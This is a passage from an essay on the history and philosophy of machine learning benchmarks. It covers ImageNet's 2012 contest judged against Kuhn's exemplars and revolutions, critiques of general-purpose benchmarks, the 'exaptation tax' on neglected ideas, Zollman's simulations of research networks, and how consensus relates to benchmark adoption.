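People may also have accepted the 2012 result because its margin was unusually large and it followed a run of earlier wins. Dotan and Milli's history does not separate these causes from the change in standards, but their conceptual point does not depend on the history. They compare the situation to a limited form of Kuhn's incommensurability, in which supporters of different model families understand each other's terms but disagree about which test should decide between them. A benchmark can therefore serve as a common measure only once they agree on the test conditions, which may be part of what they disagree about.

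These conditions also have social drawbacks. Expensive hardware favours rich companies, and very large datasets about people can threaten their privacy. Dotan and Milli cite an estimate that training one especially large language model released more than three times as much carbon as a car does in its lifetime. They compare dependence on such equipment to dependence on golden rice, a genetically modified crop meant to prevent vitamin A deficiency. Even if the rice is cheap, farmers who grow it rely on a supplier, as they would not if they grew local vegetables rich in the vitamin. A reader may think better image recognition is worth these drawbacks, but Dotan and Milli object that a field that ranks methods by accuracy alone makes such judgements without discussing them.

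### Tests that claim to cover everything

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that researchers present some well-known benchmarks as tests of vision or language in general, although each is a limited collection that particular people put together from what was available. They compare these benchmarks to the museum in a 1974 Sesame Street picture book, where Grover visits rooms that supposedly hold everything in the whole wide world, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds the outdoors.

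Proponents of this view worry about construct validity, or how well a test represents what people claim to measure with it. The GLUE benchmark is supposed to test general understanding of language. Its makers asked colleagues informally for suggestions, received about 30 and narrowed them to nine, partly for practical reasons such as licensing and file formats. All nine tasks are in English, and none tests pragmatics, the ways people mean more than their words literally say. ImageNet took its categories, including individual dog breeds, from WordNet, a database of English words that linguists had built for another purpose. In the 2011 version, 45 per cent of the images came from the United States and only about 1 per cent each from China and India.

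DARPA's speech contests were less open to this objection, because transcribing recordings is useful in itself and nobody needed to treat it as a stand-in for intelligence. Raji and colleagues think that researchers went wrong when they extended the same format to abilities nobody had defined. Companies then repeated the claims about general ability in their publicity. In January 2021, for example, Microsoft described a model's score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, as an important milestone toward general AI.

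Treating a benchmark as a test of general ability can narrow a field in a way that small, specific benchmarks do not. People who believe that a test covers language in general have no reason to look for what it leaves out, whereas people using a test they know covers only speech transcription are aware that it omits the rest of language. Raji and colleagues also cite Kiri Wagstaff, a machine learning researcher who remarked in 2012 that many researchers had pursued the best classifier of irises or mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany or mycology.

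A defender could point out that GLUE's makers soon replaced it with a broader test, but Raji and colleagues answer that adding tasks to a benchmark will not make it complete. A better defence is that a test can rank methods well without representing everything. Hardt's experiment with ImageNot, a deliberately different copy of ImageNet, supports this for image models. But a reliable ranking on one task does not show whether a better score means better vision. Raji and colleagues argue from two case studies and some revealing quotations, and do not measure how many researchers mistook these benchmarks for general tests. They would keep benchmarks for well-defined tasks and study broader abilities in other ways, such as analysing a system's errors or removing its parts one at a time to see what each contributes.

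### The exaptation tax

Lotfi and colleagues take the argument further by asking what happens to ideas that score badly now but would be valuable later. They borrow the term "exaptation" from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba, who used it for traits that evolved for one function and then took on another. Jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals, for example, became the small bones of the middle ear. Similarly, engineers developed magnetrons for radar, which later became the basis of microwave ovens. Riemann's geometry of 1854 had no use in physics until Einstein needed it for general relativity about sixty years later. The graphics processors that trained AlexNet were originally for video games and film effects.

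In each case, something had to survive until a second use for it appeared. Lotfi and colleagues argue that such survival is less likely in a field with one dominant standard, and call the loss an "exaptation tax". They think the tax matters more as researchers turn to questions about safety and alignment, which have no agreed measure. They say benchmarks govern research at three levels.

Benchmarks can narrow who takes part in a community. Researchers need computing power, engineering support and familiarity with the standard datasets, and those who lack them often drop out before anyone rejects them. The neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and physicists who helped to found NeurIPS have largely moved to the margins of such conferences. Lotfi and colleagues think this matters because important work often combines ideas from separate communities. Their example is attention, a technique that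 lets a network weigh how relevant each word in a passage is to the others. It came out of research on translation, which combined machine learning and computational linguistics, and became the basis of the transformer, the design behind current language models. AlphaFold2 then adapted it to predict the shapes of proteins, which led to a Nobel Prize in 2024. Nobody could have planned this route from linguistics to biology. However, translation researchers had their own benchmarks for much of this time, so the example is a stronger argument for keeping communities separate than against benchmarks.

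Benchmarks also influence what the remaining researchers work on. A new approach competes with methods that have had years of tuning and of software and hardware development, so its supporters must rebuild much of this to get comparable results. Forcada and Ñeco described an early neural approach to translation in 1997, but statistical methods dominated for many more years because the benchmarks and the engineering suited them. Support vector machines did better than neural networks on the benchmarks of the late 1990s and early 2000s, and most researchers turned to them. Lotfi and colleagues call this shift locally rational but ultimately misleading, since deep networks later overtook everything else.

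Finally, no test can score a benefit that depends on a problem nobody has thought of yet. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They did not claim that their images were better than those of existing methods. One reviewer wrote that the paper "may not yet be quite strong enough" for NeurIPS, but it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

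These examples are weaker evidence against benchmarks than they seem. The conference accepted the GAN paper, so its reviewers recognised an idea whose value did not show in its scores. Neural networks lost ground around 2000 partly because they were hard to train on the computers of the time and because support vector machines had an attractive theory, which is a merit other than accuracy. More work on neural networks in 1999 might have achieved little without graphics processors and large datasets. Researchers returned to both neural networks and neural translation after these did well on benchmarks. Lotfi and colleagues accept this point about translation, and claim only that benchmarks can delay a change until the new method can immediately outscore existing ones.

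### The objection from success

Lotfi and colleagues do not dispute that the field is more productive than ever, but say that benchmarks have "harvested more than" they have "planted". A contest can identify the best available method, but someone has to develop that method first. Neural networks were available in 2012 because a few people had kept working on them through long periods when they were out of favour: Rosenblatt in the 1950s, Hinton and Rumelhart in the 1980s, and Bengio and LeCun in the following decades.

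This answer is reasonable but incomplete. Selection does require something to select from, but LeCun and Bengio did their later work when benchmarks were already common, and LeCun helped create one. Benchmarking at that time evidently left room for an unfashionable method, so the critics need to show that there is less room now. Their best reason for thinking so is the loop that Koch and Peterson describe, in which a single method absorbs most of the money and talent.

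### Lost ideas that nobody can see

A harder objection is that nobody can observe an idea that a field failed to develop. The critics know about the cases on their list only because those ideas eventually succeeded. Lotfi and colleagues raise this objection themselves and concede that they cannot name the losses. They compare themselves to conservation biologists, who cannot say which extinct species would have proved essential but still have good grounds for protecting variety. They also point to evidence that AI research has become less diverse.

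The comparison supports keeping some variety, but it does not help anyone decide how much. Protecting unpromising research uses money and people that could have gone to promising research, and no one can weigh that against the loss from abandoning the unpromising research, because that loss is invisible.

Donoho comes closer to a concrete case in a footnote arguing that deep learning was not uniquely suited to its role. The footnote says that other designs, easier to explain and needing much less computing power to run, could have matched AlexNet's improvement in 2012. If somebody had entered one, it might have attracted the investment and the long line of improved successors that AlexNet did. This suggests that one contest can influence which of several possible directions a field takes. It does not show that benchmarks suppressed a rival, because Donoho relies on what researchers know now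 and does not say that anyone was ready to enter such a design at the time.

### Zollman's model

The philosopher Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) uses a computer simulation to study how much scientists should know about each other's results. In a simulation, unlike in history, researchers can count how often a community abandons the better idea. Lotfi and colleagues cite the paper to support using several standards of evaluation.

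Zollman's example has four medical researchers, A to D, who can use an old treatment with a well-known success rate or a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses whichever treatment seems more likely to be better. The new one is in fact better, but an unlucky trial can suggest otherwise. Such a trial has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. C and D try the new treatment, both have unlucky trials, and all four researchers hear about both. Each then updates by Bayes's rule, which multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6 for each bad result:

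*new odds = old odds × (0.4/0.6)²*

D began with a probability of 0.66, or odds of 0.66/0.34 = 1.94. The new odds are 0.86, which is a probability of 0.46.

| Researcher | Probability that the new treatment is better, before | After hearing both bad results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 |

Everyone's probability is now below 0.5, so all four use the old treatment. Trials of the old treatment give no evidence about the new one, so the four never discover their mistake. The chance of two unlucky trials is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If D had not heard about C's trial, D's probability would have fallen only to about 0.56. D would have kept testing the new treatment, and each further trial would have had a 60 per cent chance of a favourable result.

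Zollman simulated small groups of researchers 10,000 times for each arrangement. In one arrangement, the researchers formed a ring and each heard only from two neighbours, while in another everybody heard from everybody. The fully connected groups agreed much sooner but settled on the worse treatment more often. Among all possible networks of six people, the proportion of possible links present predicted success better than any other common network measure, and groups with fewer links did better. In a sparse network, unlucky results reach only a few people at first, so somebody usually keeps testing the better option.

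A public leaderboard resembles the fully connected group, since everyone sees every score at once. If a promising method scores poorly several times in a row, all its supporters may abandon it at the same time, and then nobody produces the results that would bring them back.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations under a wider range of conditions and found that the benefit of limiting communication is fragile. Zollman's two treatments had almost identical success rates, 50 and 50.1 per cent. In groups of ten, the ring lost its advantage once the better treatment succeeded 52.5 per cent of the time. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original rates, the fully connected group chose correctly in 99.12 per cent of runs and the ring in 100 per cent, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully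 connected group. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only when a question is hard to settle, because there are few researchers, little data or hardly any difference between the options.

Popular benchmarks seldom meet those conditions, since they have thousands of users and often large test sets. The model also assumes that each treatment has a fixed success rate, which researchers may misjudge through bad luck. But support vector machines really did score better than neural networks around 2000, before neural networks and the computers that ran them improved. Most of Lotfi and colleagues' examples are likewise of weak methods that later became good, so Zollman's result, which is about good methods that look bad for a time, supports their argument less directly than they suggest.

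One of Zollman's findings does hold up in all the models Rosenstock and colleagues discuss: a community does better if its members disagree for a while before they settle. They add that hiding results is a poor way to maintain that disagreement. Researchers who are stubborn, or who make a point of exploring, can keep testing an unpopular option while everybody shares all the data. In machine learning, this would mean keeping the leaderboard and making sure that some people can ignore it without being penalized.

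Lotfi and colleagues propose ways to protect unconventional work. A conference could rank the same submissions twice, once for novelty and once for benchmark performance, and accept the best papers from each list. It could also choose at random among papers that reviewers find almost equally good. Funders could support unconventional work for a limited time and then check what came of it. Researchers would still have to meet some standard, such as rigour or conceptual clarity. They admit that nobody can reliably tell which neglected ideas are good, and accept that some of the protected work will fail.

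## Whether a benchmark is an exemplar in Kuhn's sense

Supporters and critics of benchmarks both use Kuhn's vocabulary to explain how a shared test influences a community. Koch and Peterson treat small gains in score as normal science, and Campolo writes that a community which accepts a benchmark takes up a form of puzzle solving. In Kuhn's account, normal science depends on exemplars, the solved problems from which scientists learn to recognise and solve similar ones. If a benchmark is an exemplar, what Kuhn wrote about anomalies, crises and revolutions should also apply to communities organised around benchmarks. The ImageNet contest of 2012 is a good test case, because most of its field changed methods soon after one result.

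### Answers without worked solutions

An exemplar such as Galileo's rolling ball includes its solution, so a student can see how to reach the answer. MNIST gives the right answer for each of its 70,000 pictures of digits, but not a method for getting from the picture to the answer. It resembles the answers at the back of a textbook more than the worked examples inside. A student can check their work against those answers, but can also reach the right one by bad reasoning.

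Researchers take their model solutions from successful entries to a benchmark rather than from the benchmark itself. Cristianini's *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence* applies Kuhn to the recent history of AI and identifies its exemplars as the field's success stories, which teach members what kinds of question and answer are appropriate. Dotan and Milli likewise trace researchers' commitment to a family of methods to a few striking successes. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, was such a success. Other researchers could copy its design and adapt it to a new task, much as Bernoulli adapted Huygens's treatment of the pendulum to a jet of water. Within about two years, R-CNN had adapted it to locating objects in pictures and beaten the best earlier results.

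Kuhn came close to the idea of a labelled dataset in his essay "Second Thoughts on Paradigms". He imagined a boy who learns to tell swans, geese and ducks apart without definitions, by hearing his father name the birds on a walk. He also described how a computer program might do the same. *Propaganda is all you need* (2024) points out that this program looks familiar to anyone who knows modern AI, because it learns from examples that people have already sorted. The comparison supports calling ImageNet's training pictures exemplars, but only for the program that learns from them. The researchers who train it can already tell a swan from a goose, and the pictures do not teach them how to build the program, which is what they need to learn.

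### What a benchmark shares with an exemplar

Even so, a benchmark does several of the things Kuhn expected of an exemplar, including picking out problems for a community to work on. Fei-Fei Li led the creation of ImageNet, and Li and Krishna (2022), in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, attribute much of the progress in object recognition to "north stars", critical problems that can draw a major effort from a whole discipline. They expect researchers to choose such problems for their importance, whereas Kuhn thought a puzzle needs an assured solution, which important problems often lack.

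In practice, researchers often seem to choose problems by Kuhn's test. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), a collection of views from several machine learning researchers, Kyunghyun Cho complained that the field concentrates far too much on simple problems whose answers are easy to verify. These problems also have the most data, so researchers can test an idea easily and improve it quickly.

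ImageNet's users had good reason to assume that solutions existed. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, at least ten paid workers labelled each photograph, and the makers removed labels on which the workers disagreed. Since people had recognised the object in every picture, it was reasonable to think that a program could too.

The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, a benchmark in sociology, came with no such assurance. Entrants had 12,942 pieces of information on each of 4,242 American families, taken from a 15-year survey. They had to predict outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores among 160 entries were 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for whether someone had been laid off.

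When a physicist fails to solve a puzzle, colleagues usually blame the physicist, but here researchers began to ask whether the puzzle could be solved at all. Freiesleben and Zezulka think the results leave the question open. The survey had three times as many variables as families, which makes patterns hard to learn. Other researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families and found influences that the survey had missed, such as one child's support from people outside her immediate family. A benchmark therefore offers puzzles with assured solutions only if its makers have independent reason to think solutions exist. ImageNet's makers had such a reason, because workers had been able to label the pictures.

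Benchmarks also help train newcomers, who can reproduce a published score, change something and see at once whether the change helped. What they learn this way depends on which methods are in favour. The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* complains that student courses in AI often ignore older techniques completely, and that researchers struggle to publish work that does not involve neural networks. Kuhn described something similar in the textbooks that scientists write after a revolution. But the ImageNet photographs were much the same before and after 2012, so the change in what students learned came from that year's winning entry and its successors.

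### The ImageNet contest of 2012

The contest ran every year from 2010 to 2017. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, then ran them on roughly 100,000 others. The organisers explain the scoring rule in Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Each photograph had only one label even if it showed several things, so a program might answer "apple" for a picture of a strawberry next to an apple and be wrong through no fault of its own. To allow for this, entrants could make five guesses for each picture:

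*error = pictures with no correct guess among the five ÷ all test pictures*

The organisers also tried a measure that allowed only one guess, and another that treated confusing two breeds of dog as a smaller mistake than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 they used only the five-guess rule.

In the strongest entries of 2010 and 2011, hand-designed software turned each picture into a long list of numbers describing its local patterns, and a support vector machine then learned to sort these lists into categories. Nobody entered a neural network until 2012, when one team submitted AlexNet, which started from the raw colour values of the pixels and learned its own way of describing a picture. AlexNet won by about ten percentage points. The runner-up used Fisher vectors, a technique from the same family as the 2011 winner's.

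Winning errors kept falling, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, and Dotan and Milli report:

| Year | Winning approach | Error (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Features designed by people | 28.2 |
| 2011 | Features designed by people | 25.8 |
| 2012 | AlexNet, a neural network | 16.4 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, a neural network | 6.7 |
| 2015 | ResNet, a neural network | 3.57 |
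| 2017 | SENet, a neural network | 2.25 |

Several researchers credit the 2012 result with changing the field's view of deep learning. Andrew Gordon Wilson, whom Goldblum and colleagues also consulted, recalled a stigma around deep learning and said it took "striking results on a benchmark the community broadly understood" to start changing minds. He thought that without such benchmarks the change might have come many years later, or not at all. That is a guess, and Wilson works on neural networks himself, but The Gradient, which is critical of deep learning's dominance, also says vision researchers were fairly sceptical until AlexNet's victory.

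The entries also changed quickly. By 2014 nearly all of them used neural networks, although Fisher vectors had done well in every contest until then. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of the rise of deep learning, treats 2013 as the first year of a paradigm shift. LeCun, Bengio and others founded a deep learning conference in 2013, and in Kuhn's account new specialist institutions usually accompany a paradigm.

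### Whether the result was a revolution

Kuhn held that supporters of rival paradigms partly disagree about standards, which is part of what he meant by incommensurability. If so, a contest that both sides accept as fair should be hard to arrange. Yet vision researchers held one, the 2012 ImageNet competition, and most of them adopted the winner's approach within about two years. Either the two approaches were never rival paradigms, in which case the change was not a revolution in Kuhn's sense, or the benchmark provided a neutral standard for comparing them.

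Kuhn's history suggests a third possibility, because he never claimed that rival camps share no standards at all. He wrote that a new paradigm is especially likely to win converts if its quantitative predictions are strikingly better, and gave Kepler's astronomical tables of 1627 as an example. Supporters of Ptolemy and Copernicus both wanted accurate planetary positions, and Kepler's tables, which were based on the sun-centred system, predicted them better than any tables based on Ptolemy's. Kuhn thought this was a major reason why astronomers accepted Copernicus.

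ImageNet did a similar job in vision, where everybody wanted programs that labelled pictures correctly. The timing of a contest can matter as much as what it measures. Copernicus's system, published in 1543, was no more accurate than Ptolemy's, so a contest on accuracy that year would not have favoured it.

Vision researchers also disagreed about standards, and the contest could not settle that disagreement. At around the same time, a leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The reviewers wanted an explanation as well as a score. AlexNet's low error rate had no bearing on whether they were right to want one, though the rapid adoption of neural networks suggests that most researchers came to care less about it. Dotan and Milli argue that the result also changed another standard,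 by teaching researchers to judge methods by how they perform with plentiful data and computing power. ImageNet was therefore a neutral test of accuracy, which both sides valued, but its influence on their other values was not neutral.

Kriegler (2022), in *Paradigmatic Revolutions in Computer Vision*, argues that Kuhn's account applies to the information sciences as well as the natural ones, but concludes that current deep learning methods "cannot fully constitute a paradigm" for vision in Kuhn's sense. Kriegler attributes the change to advances in technology and describes vision researchers as eager to accept the new models. Kuhn's revolutions usually start with a crisis, but the older vision methods were not obviously in one. Their best error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points in 2011, and although it did not improve in 2012, one such year is weak evidence of a crisis. The doubts Wilson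 recalled were about neural networks, not the methods that were winning at the time.

Kriegler's conclusion is also plausible if "paradigm" has Kuhn's broad sense, which includes shared formulas and models as well as exemplars. Preetum Nakkiran, another researcher in Goldblum and colleagues' collection, noted that the field has no precise definition of a deep network. Any definition has to include all successful designs, present and future, without including every possible program.

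Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that no theory tells researchers how to choose a network's main settings, so they rely on extensive search and expert intuition. "Scaling laws" are some evidence on the other side. These simple formulas predict how far a network's error will fall as researchers add data, computing power or parameters, and they hold across many orders of magnitude. They look more like the shared generalisations of a paradigm than anything the field had in 2012. Nguyen does call deep learning a paradigm, but uses the word for a framework of assumptions and basic methods, a less demanding sense than Kuhn's broad one.

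Evidence from the wording of scientific papers is mixed. *Geometric Signatures of Conceptual Reorganization* (2026) looked for upheavals in the literature around five developments, including special relativity, Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the Higgs mechanism. Deep learning disturbed its literature more than any other candidate concept. But like the Higgs mechanism, and unlike Gödel's theorems, it became harder to separate from the surrounding literature as that literature grew. Physicists generally regard the Higgs mechanism as part of their standard theory, not a break with earlier physics.

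The analysis also places deep learning's turning point in 2011, a year before AlexNet won the ImageNet competition. Neural networks had begun to win smaller vision contests by then, so AlexNet's win may have sped up a change already under way. However, the analysis relies on changes in wording, which are indirect evidence of what researchers believed, and it may not date the turning point to the exact year.

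On balance, 2012 looks like a revolution in only one respect. Vision researchers replaced the solution they imitated, which is a change of paradigm in Kuhn's narrow sense, and they weighted some of their values differently. But they kept the same pictures, categories and scoring rule. Electricians who accepted Franklin's theory changed their view of which facts needed explaining, while the task of labelling ImageNet's photographs did not change in a comparable way.

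### Why saturation does not lead to a crisis

Benchmark saturation is nearly the opposite of an anomaly in Kuhn's sense. An anomaly is a problem that the accepted theory fails to solve, whereas a benchmark saturates when current methods solve it too easily. In 2015 ResNet became the first ImageNet winner with a lower error rate than a trained person, who misses about 5 per cent of the pictures. By 2017 the winning error was below 2.5 per cent, and the organisers then retired the classification contest. Vision researchers needed a harder test, but they had no reason to lose confidence in neural networks.

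This change of test causes so little trouble because of what Campolo calls "extrapolation", the habit of reading successively harder benchmarks as steady progress. "State of the art" means the best current result, not a goal, so nobody has to decide whether the field has reached its goal or gone in the wrong direction. Campolo connects this with "presentism", the historian François Hartog's term for an experience of time in which only the present counts.

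Campolo's account explains the quiet replacement of benchmarks better than it explains 2012. Projecting the 2011 improvement forward would have given a winning error of about 23.4 per cent. The older methods fell short of that, and AlexNet did far better. This break in the succession happened within a single benchmark, and it was easy to see because the test had stayed the same. The account also allows for "stagnation followed by growth", one of the shapes that other researchers have found in histories of benchmark scores. But it gives no way to tell when researchers will treat a sudden jump as a reason to change methods rather than as one more improvement. Campolo has not tested the idea against such histories.

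A failure that the score does not reflect is a better candidate for an anomaly. Image classifiers are much more likely to recognise a cow on grass than one on a beach, which suggests that they rely partly on the background. Small corruptions of a picture can also sharply reduce their accuracy. These results seem to conflict with the idea that a program with a low error rate recognises objects. In 2019, however, researchers turned such corruptions into another benchmark, and so into another puzzle. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025), a review of crowdsourcing research that uses Kuhn's phases, points out that scientists normally treat anomalies this way at first.

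Cho thinks making a benchmark out of an anomaly is a mistake when the problem is coping with unfamiliar conditions. Researchers who have seen the new test, or even just their scores on it, know something about which conditions to prepare for, but in practice the difficulty comes from conditions they have not seen. If Cho is right, the benchmark can hide the failure that made the anomaly interesting.

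### What a score entitles researchers to conclude

Freiesleben and Zezulka compare benchmarks to school examinations and intelligence tests, where a score means little until someone explains what it measures. To draw more general conclusions from a score, researchers need more assumptions and more evidence for them. The ImageNet case requires three steps, each depending on the one before.

| Conclusion from a low error rate | What else must be true | Evidence for ImageNet |
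|---|---|---|
| The program will do as well on more pictures of the same kind | The test pictures are numerous, come at random from that population, and have not influenced the program | Good, although researchers reused the same test pictures for years |
| It will do as well on other collections of pictures | Results stay similar when the pictures, categories or scoring rule change | Poor for error rates, good for rankings |
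| It is good at recognising images in general | The categories, pictures and scoring rule represent that ability | Fair, with clear limits |

Some of the evidence for the second step comes from researchers who rebuilt the test by collecting new pictures with the original procedure. Well-known programs did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new pictures, but their order stayed the same. In another study, 16 ImageNet models kept almost the same order on other image collections. For the third step, the scoring rule is a weak point. If a picture is labelled "miniature schnauzer", a program that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks. One that guesses standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier gets none, though all five are sensible guesses for a dog on a street. About a fifth of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible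 label. When experts supplied all the suitable labels, the gains of one model over another shrank.

Freiesleben and Zezulka think ResNet's 3.57 per cent error rate justifies the conclusion that it was better at classifying images than the programs it beat, and they argue that this is enough for tracking engineering progress. It does not justify the conclusion that programs had learned to see better than people, or even that they had solved image classification. Rankings are not always reliable either. When researchers resampled the test data in the Fragile Families Challenge, the leading entry for predicting grades changed more than half the time.

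A score is a poor match for Kuhn's solved puzzle. Clairaut's calculation of the motion of the moon's perigee was a solution without being compared to other attempts, and other astronomers could follow each step and reuse it. A benchmark score is most trustworthy as a comparison between entries, and it does not show why one did better. AlexNet combined a large network, fast graphics processors and a new training technique called dropout, and its error rate alone could not show how much each contributed. Nguyen notes that comparisons between methods can also depend on how carefully their makers chose the settings. Researchers who want to imitate a winning entry have to work out which features to copy, usually by removing or changing them one at a time and rerunning the benchmark.

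A benchmark resembles an exemplar in the problems and standards it provides. ImageNet gave vision researchers puzzles, good reason to think the puzzles had answers, and a rule for judging attempts, but the model solution came from AlexNet. In Kuhn's account one achievement provides all of these, so a community that gives up the achievement has to rethink its problems and standards as well. Researchers who use benchmarks can replace the method and keep the benchmark, or the reverse. Vision researchers kept ImageNet when they gave up Fisher vectors, and they kept neural networks when the ImageNet contest ended.

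## Whether agreement comes before the benchmark or after it

Vision researchers could change their methods and keep ImageNet because they already agreed that a program should name the objects in a photograph. Theories of benchmarking differ on how much of this agreement a community needs before it starts benchmarking. Sim expected benchmarks to come from fields whose members already felt they belonged together, collaborated and compared results. The history of DARPA's speech contests suggests that a funder can give a test to researchers who have less in common, and some agreement will follow.

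Whether the two accounts conflict depends on what researchers are agreeing about. They can agree on what the task is, how to score it, which methods are promising, or simply that they work in the same field and ought to compare results. The speech researchers of 1987 disagreed mainly about methods, which Sim's theory allows. The accounts conflict over researchers who do not yet accept a common test as the way to compare their work. Sim's theory implies that if a benchmark is offered to them, only its makers will use it. The speech contests suggest that such researchers may try it for another reason, such as a grant, and accept it later.

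Almost any history fits Sim's claim that knowledge and consensus move in lock-step, which makes the conflict harder to test. Only a community that started with no agreement would contradict the claim, and it is hard to see how its members could compete on the same benchmark.

### Pugh's plea for partial consensus

Pugh (2001), in *Evaluating Research on Software Design and Productivity*, described this problem in his own field, programming languages, which had not solved it. The main conference on the design and implementation of programming languages published very few papers on design and a great many on making programs run 1 to 4 per cent faster. Pugh thought this was because reviewers knew how to judge a gain in speed but had more trouble judging, say, a tool that warns programmers about likely mistakes. The tool's makers can count its false alarms, but they can't count the mistakes it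 misses without a complete list of the mistakes in the code. Experiments with programmers would help, but Pugh thought they were too difficult and expensive to require of every paper.

Pugh was also dissatisfied with the benchmarks that researchers on program speed already shared. One of them, a Java database program, spent most of its time in a hand-written sorting routine. Several groups had published ways to remove unnecessary locking from Java programs, which could make this one about 15 per cent faster. Replacing 20 lines of the benchmark with Java's built-in sort cut its running time by half. A good programmer would have done that at once, but researchers treated the benchmark's code as fixed. Because they had agreed on the test and the score, they put their effort into a problem that hardly mattered.

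Pugh wanted researchers to build benchmarks and to reach "(partial) consensus" on how to judge one another, but did not say which should come first. The histories of successful benchmarks suggest that consensus need only be partial, because people must agree on some things but can leave others open.

### Three histories

Fei-Fei Li started planning ImageNet in 2006, when most researchers were trying to improve their algorithms rather than their data. Between July 2008 and April 2010, about 49,000 people in 167 countries sorted and labelled candidate pictures, working through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. Li's group presented the collection as a poster at a leading computer vision conference in 2009. At that point, ImageNet was still one laboratory's test and not yet a standard in Sim's sense.

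Li then approached the organisers of PASCAL VOC, a contest that had run since 2005, and the first ImageNet contest took place alongside theirs in 2010. Eleven teams entered that year, and fewer did in 2011. Nothing in these two years suggested that ImageNet would reorganise the field. AlexNet's victory in 2012 probably raised ImageNet's reputation as much as AlexNet's own.

| Benchmark | Who proposed it | What researchers agreed on beforehand | What they agreed on afterwards |
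|---|---|---|---|
| CppETS | Researchers who built and studied such tools | They worked in one field, should compare their tools, and had trouble with parsing | The results matched their experience, but few people outside the circle adopted the test |
| DARPA speech recognition | Officials at a funding agency | A program should get the words right | The score could choose between methods, and statistical methods were the ones to use |
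| ImageNet | One university group, later joined by the organisers of an older contest | A program should name objects in photographs, and contests were a fair way to rank programs | Large neural networks trained on a great deal of data were the place to start |

In all three cases, the researchers had a workable idea of the task before the benchmark arrived. Any agreement on a method came afterwards. As evidence of what benchmarks do for a field, Sim's talk quotes Raj Reddy, whose team entered the rule-based system that lost DARPA's 1987 contest. Reddy later said of speech research that once groups tested competing models on common data, successful ideas seemed to "appear magically in other systems within a few months". His testimony carries some weight because he had backed an approach that the contests helped to displace.

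CppETS had the most careful preparation but spread the least. Sim's timeline for it runs from 1998 to 2003 and includes papers, meetings and laboratory work, roughly following the theory's recommendations. Sim and colleagues considered their reverse engineering work a success that had advanced research, which may be true for the small group who took part. But the case suggests that readiness is not enough to make a benchmark spread. DARPA had grants to offer, and ImageNet drew on a much larger field, where a contest could attract attention from people who had never met its makers.

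The speech case fits Sim's account least well, because a funder, DARPA, made the proposal. But DARPA built on some existing agreement. Linguists and engineers who disagreed about how people understand speech could all tell whether a program had transcribed a sentence correctly. A funder would have had more trouble with a contest in "understanding", because the entrants might not have recognised each other's successes.

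### Users who disagree about the task

Language researchers do have benchmarks for understanding and similar abilities, so we can ask how far the people who use them agree. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues (2023) surveyed 46 practitioners, 32 of them academic researchers, about eight tasks: sentiment analysis, natural language inference, question answering, summarisation, machine translation, recognising names, dependency parsing (identifying which words in a sentence depend on which) and coreference resolution (identifying which expressions refer to the same thing). Participants rated, from 1 to 6, how clearly and consistently the field defines each task they knew.

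No task received a 6 from everybody, though translation and coreference were rated comparatively highly. Ratings ranged from 2 to 6 for sentiment analysis and for natural language inference, in which a program decides whether one sentence follows from another. Both of these tasks had popular benchmarks, so people had used the same tests for years while disagreeing about whether their field knew what it was testing.

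Alongside the survey, Subramonian and colleagues studied the literature. For each task, they took the two to four benchmarks that participants mentioned most often and listed the abilities that the makers said they were testing. The lists overlapped but often differed. For example, two summarisation benchmarks were both meant to test language understanding, but one was also meant to test the ability to produce new wording, and the other to test knowledge from outside the article.

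Subramonian and colleagues distinguish this sort of disagreement, about the task, from disagreement about whether a test measures the task well. Their participants thought that the field defined translation fairly clearly, but they had a low opinion of the automatic scores, which often match human judgements of a translation poorly. In natural language inference, the disagreement is about the task, because readers often differ about whether one sentence follows from another. The best-known datasets still accept only one answer as correct. This convention gives researchers a score to compare, as a similar one did at TREC, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

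These results count against the strong form of each view, since the benchmarks spread without full agreement on the task and their popularity did not produce it. They give little evidence about whether agreement or the benchmark came first, because the survey took place only once. The survey also measured agreement indirectly, because Subramonian and colleagues could not compare 46 people's own definitions of each task and instead asked how clear the field's definition seemed. Two participants could both give question answering a 6 while defining it differently. Most ratings were 4 or above, and the sample probably leaned towards English speakers in the United States.

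Participants tended loosely to think better of benchmarks for tasks that seemed well defined. Clear tasks may lead to good benchmarks, or years of using a good benchmark may make a task seem clear. Subramonian and colleagues give an example of the second. They think SQuAD, a 2016 collection of questions about short passages, arguably shifted what researchers meant by question answering from open-ended searching for information towards reading comprehension. If so, agreement followed the benchmark, though on a narrower task.

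### Benchmarks that few people use

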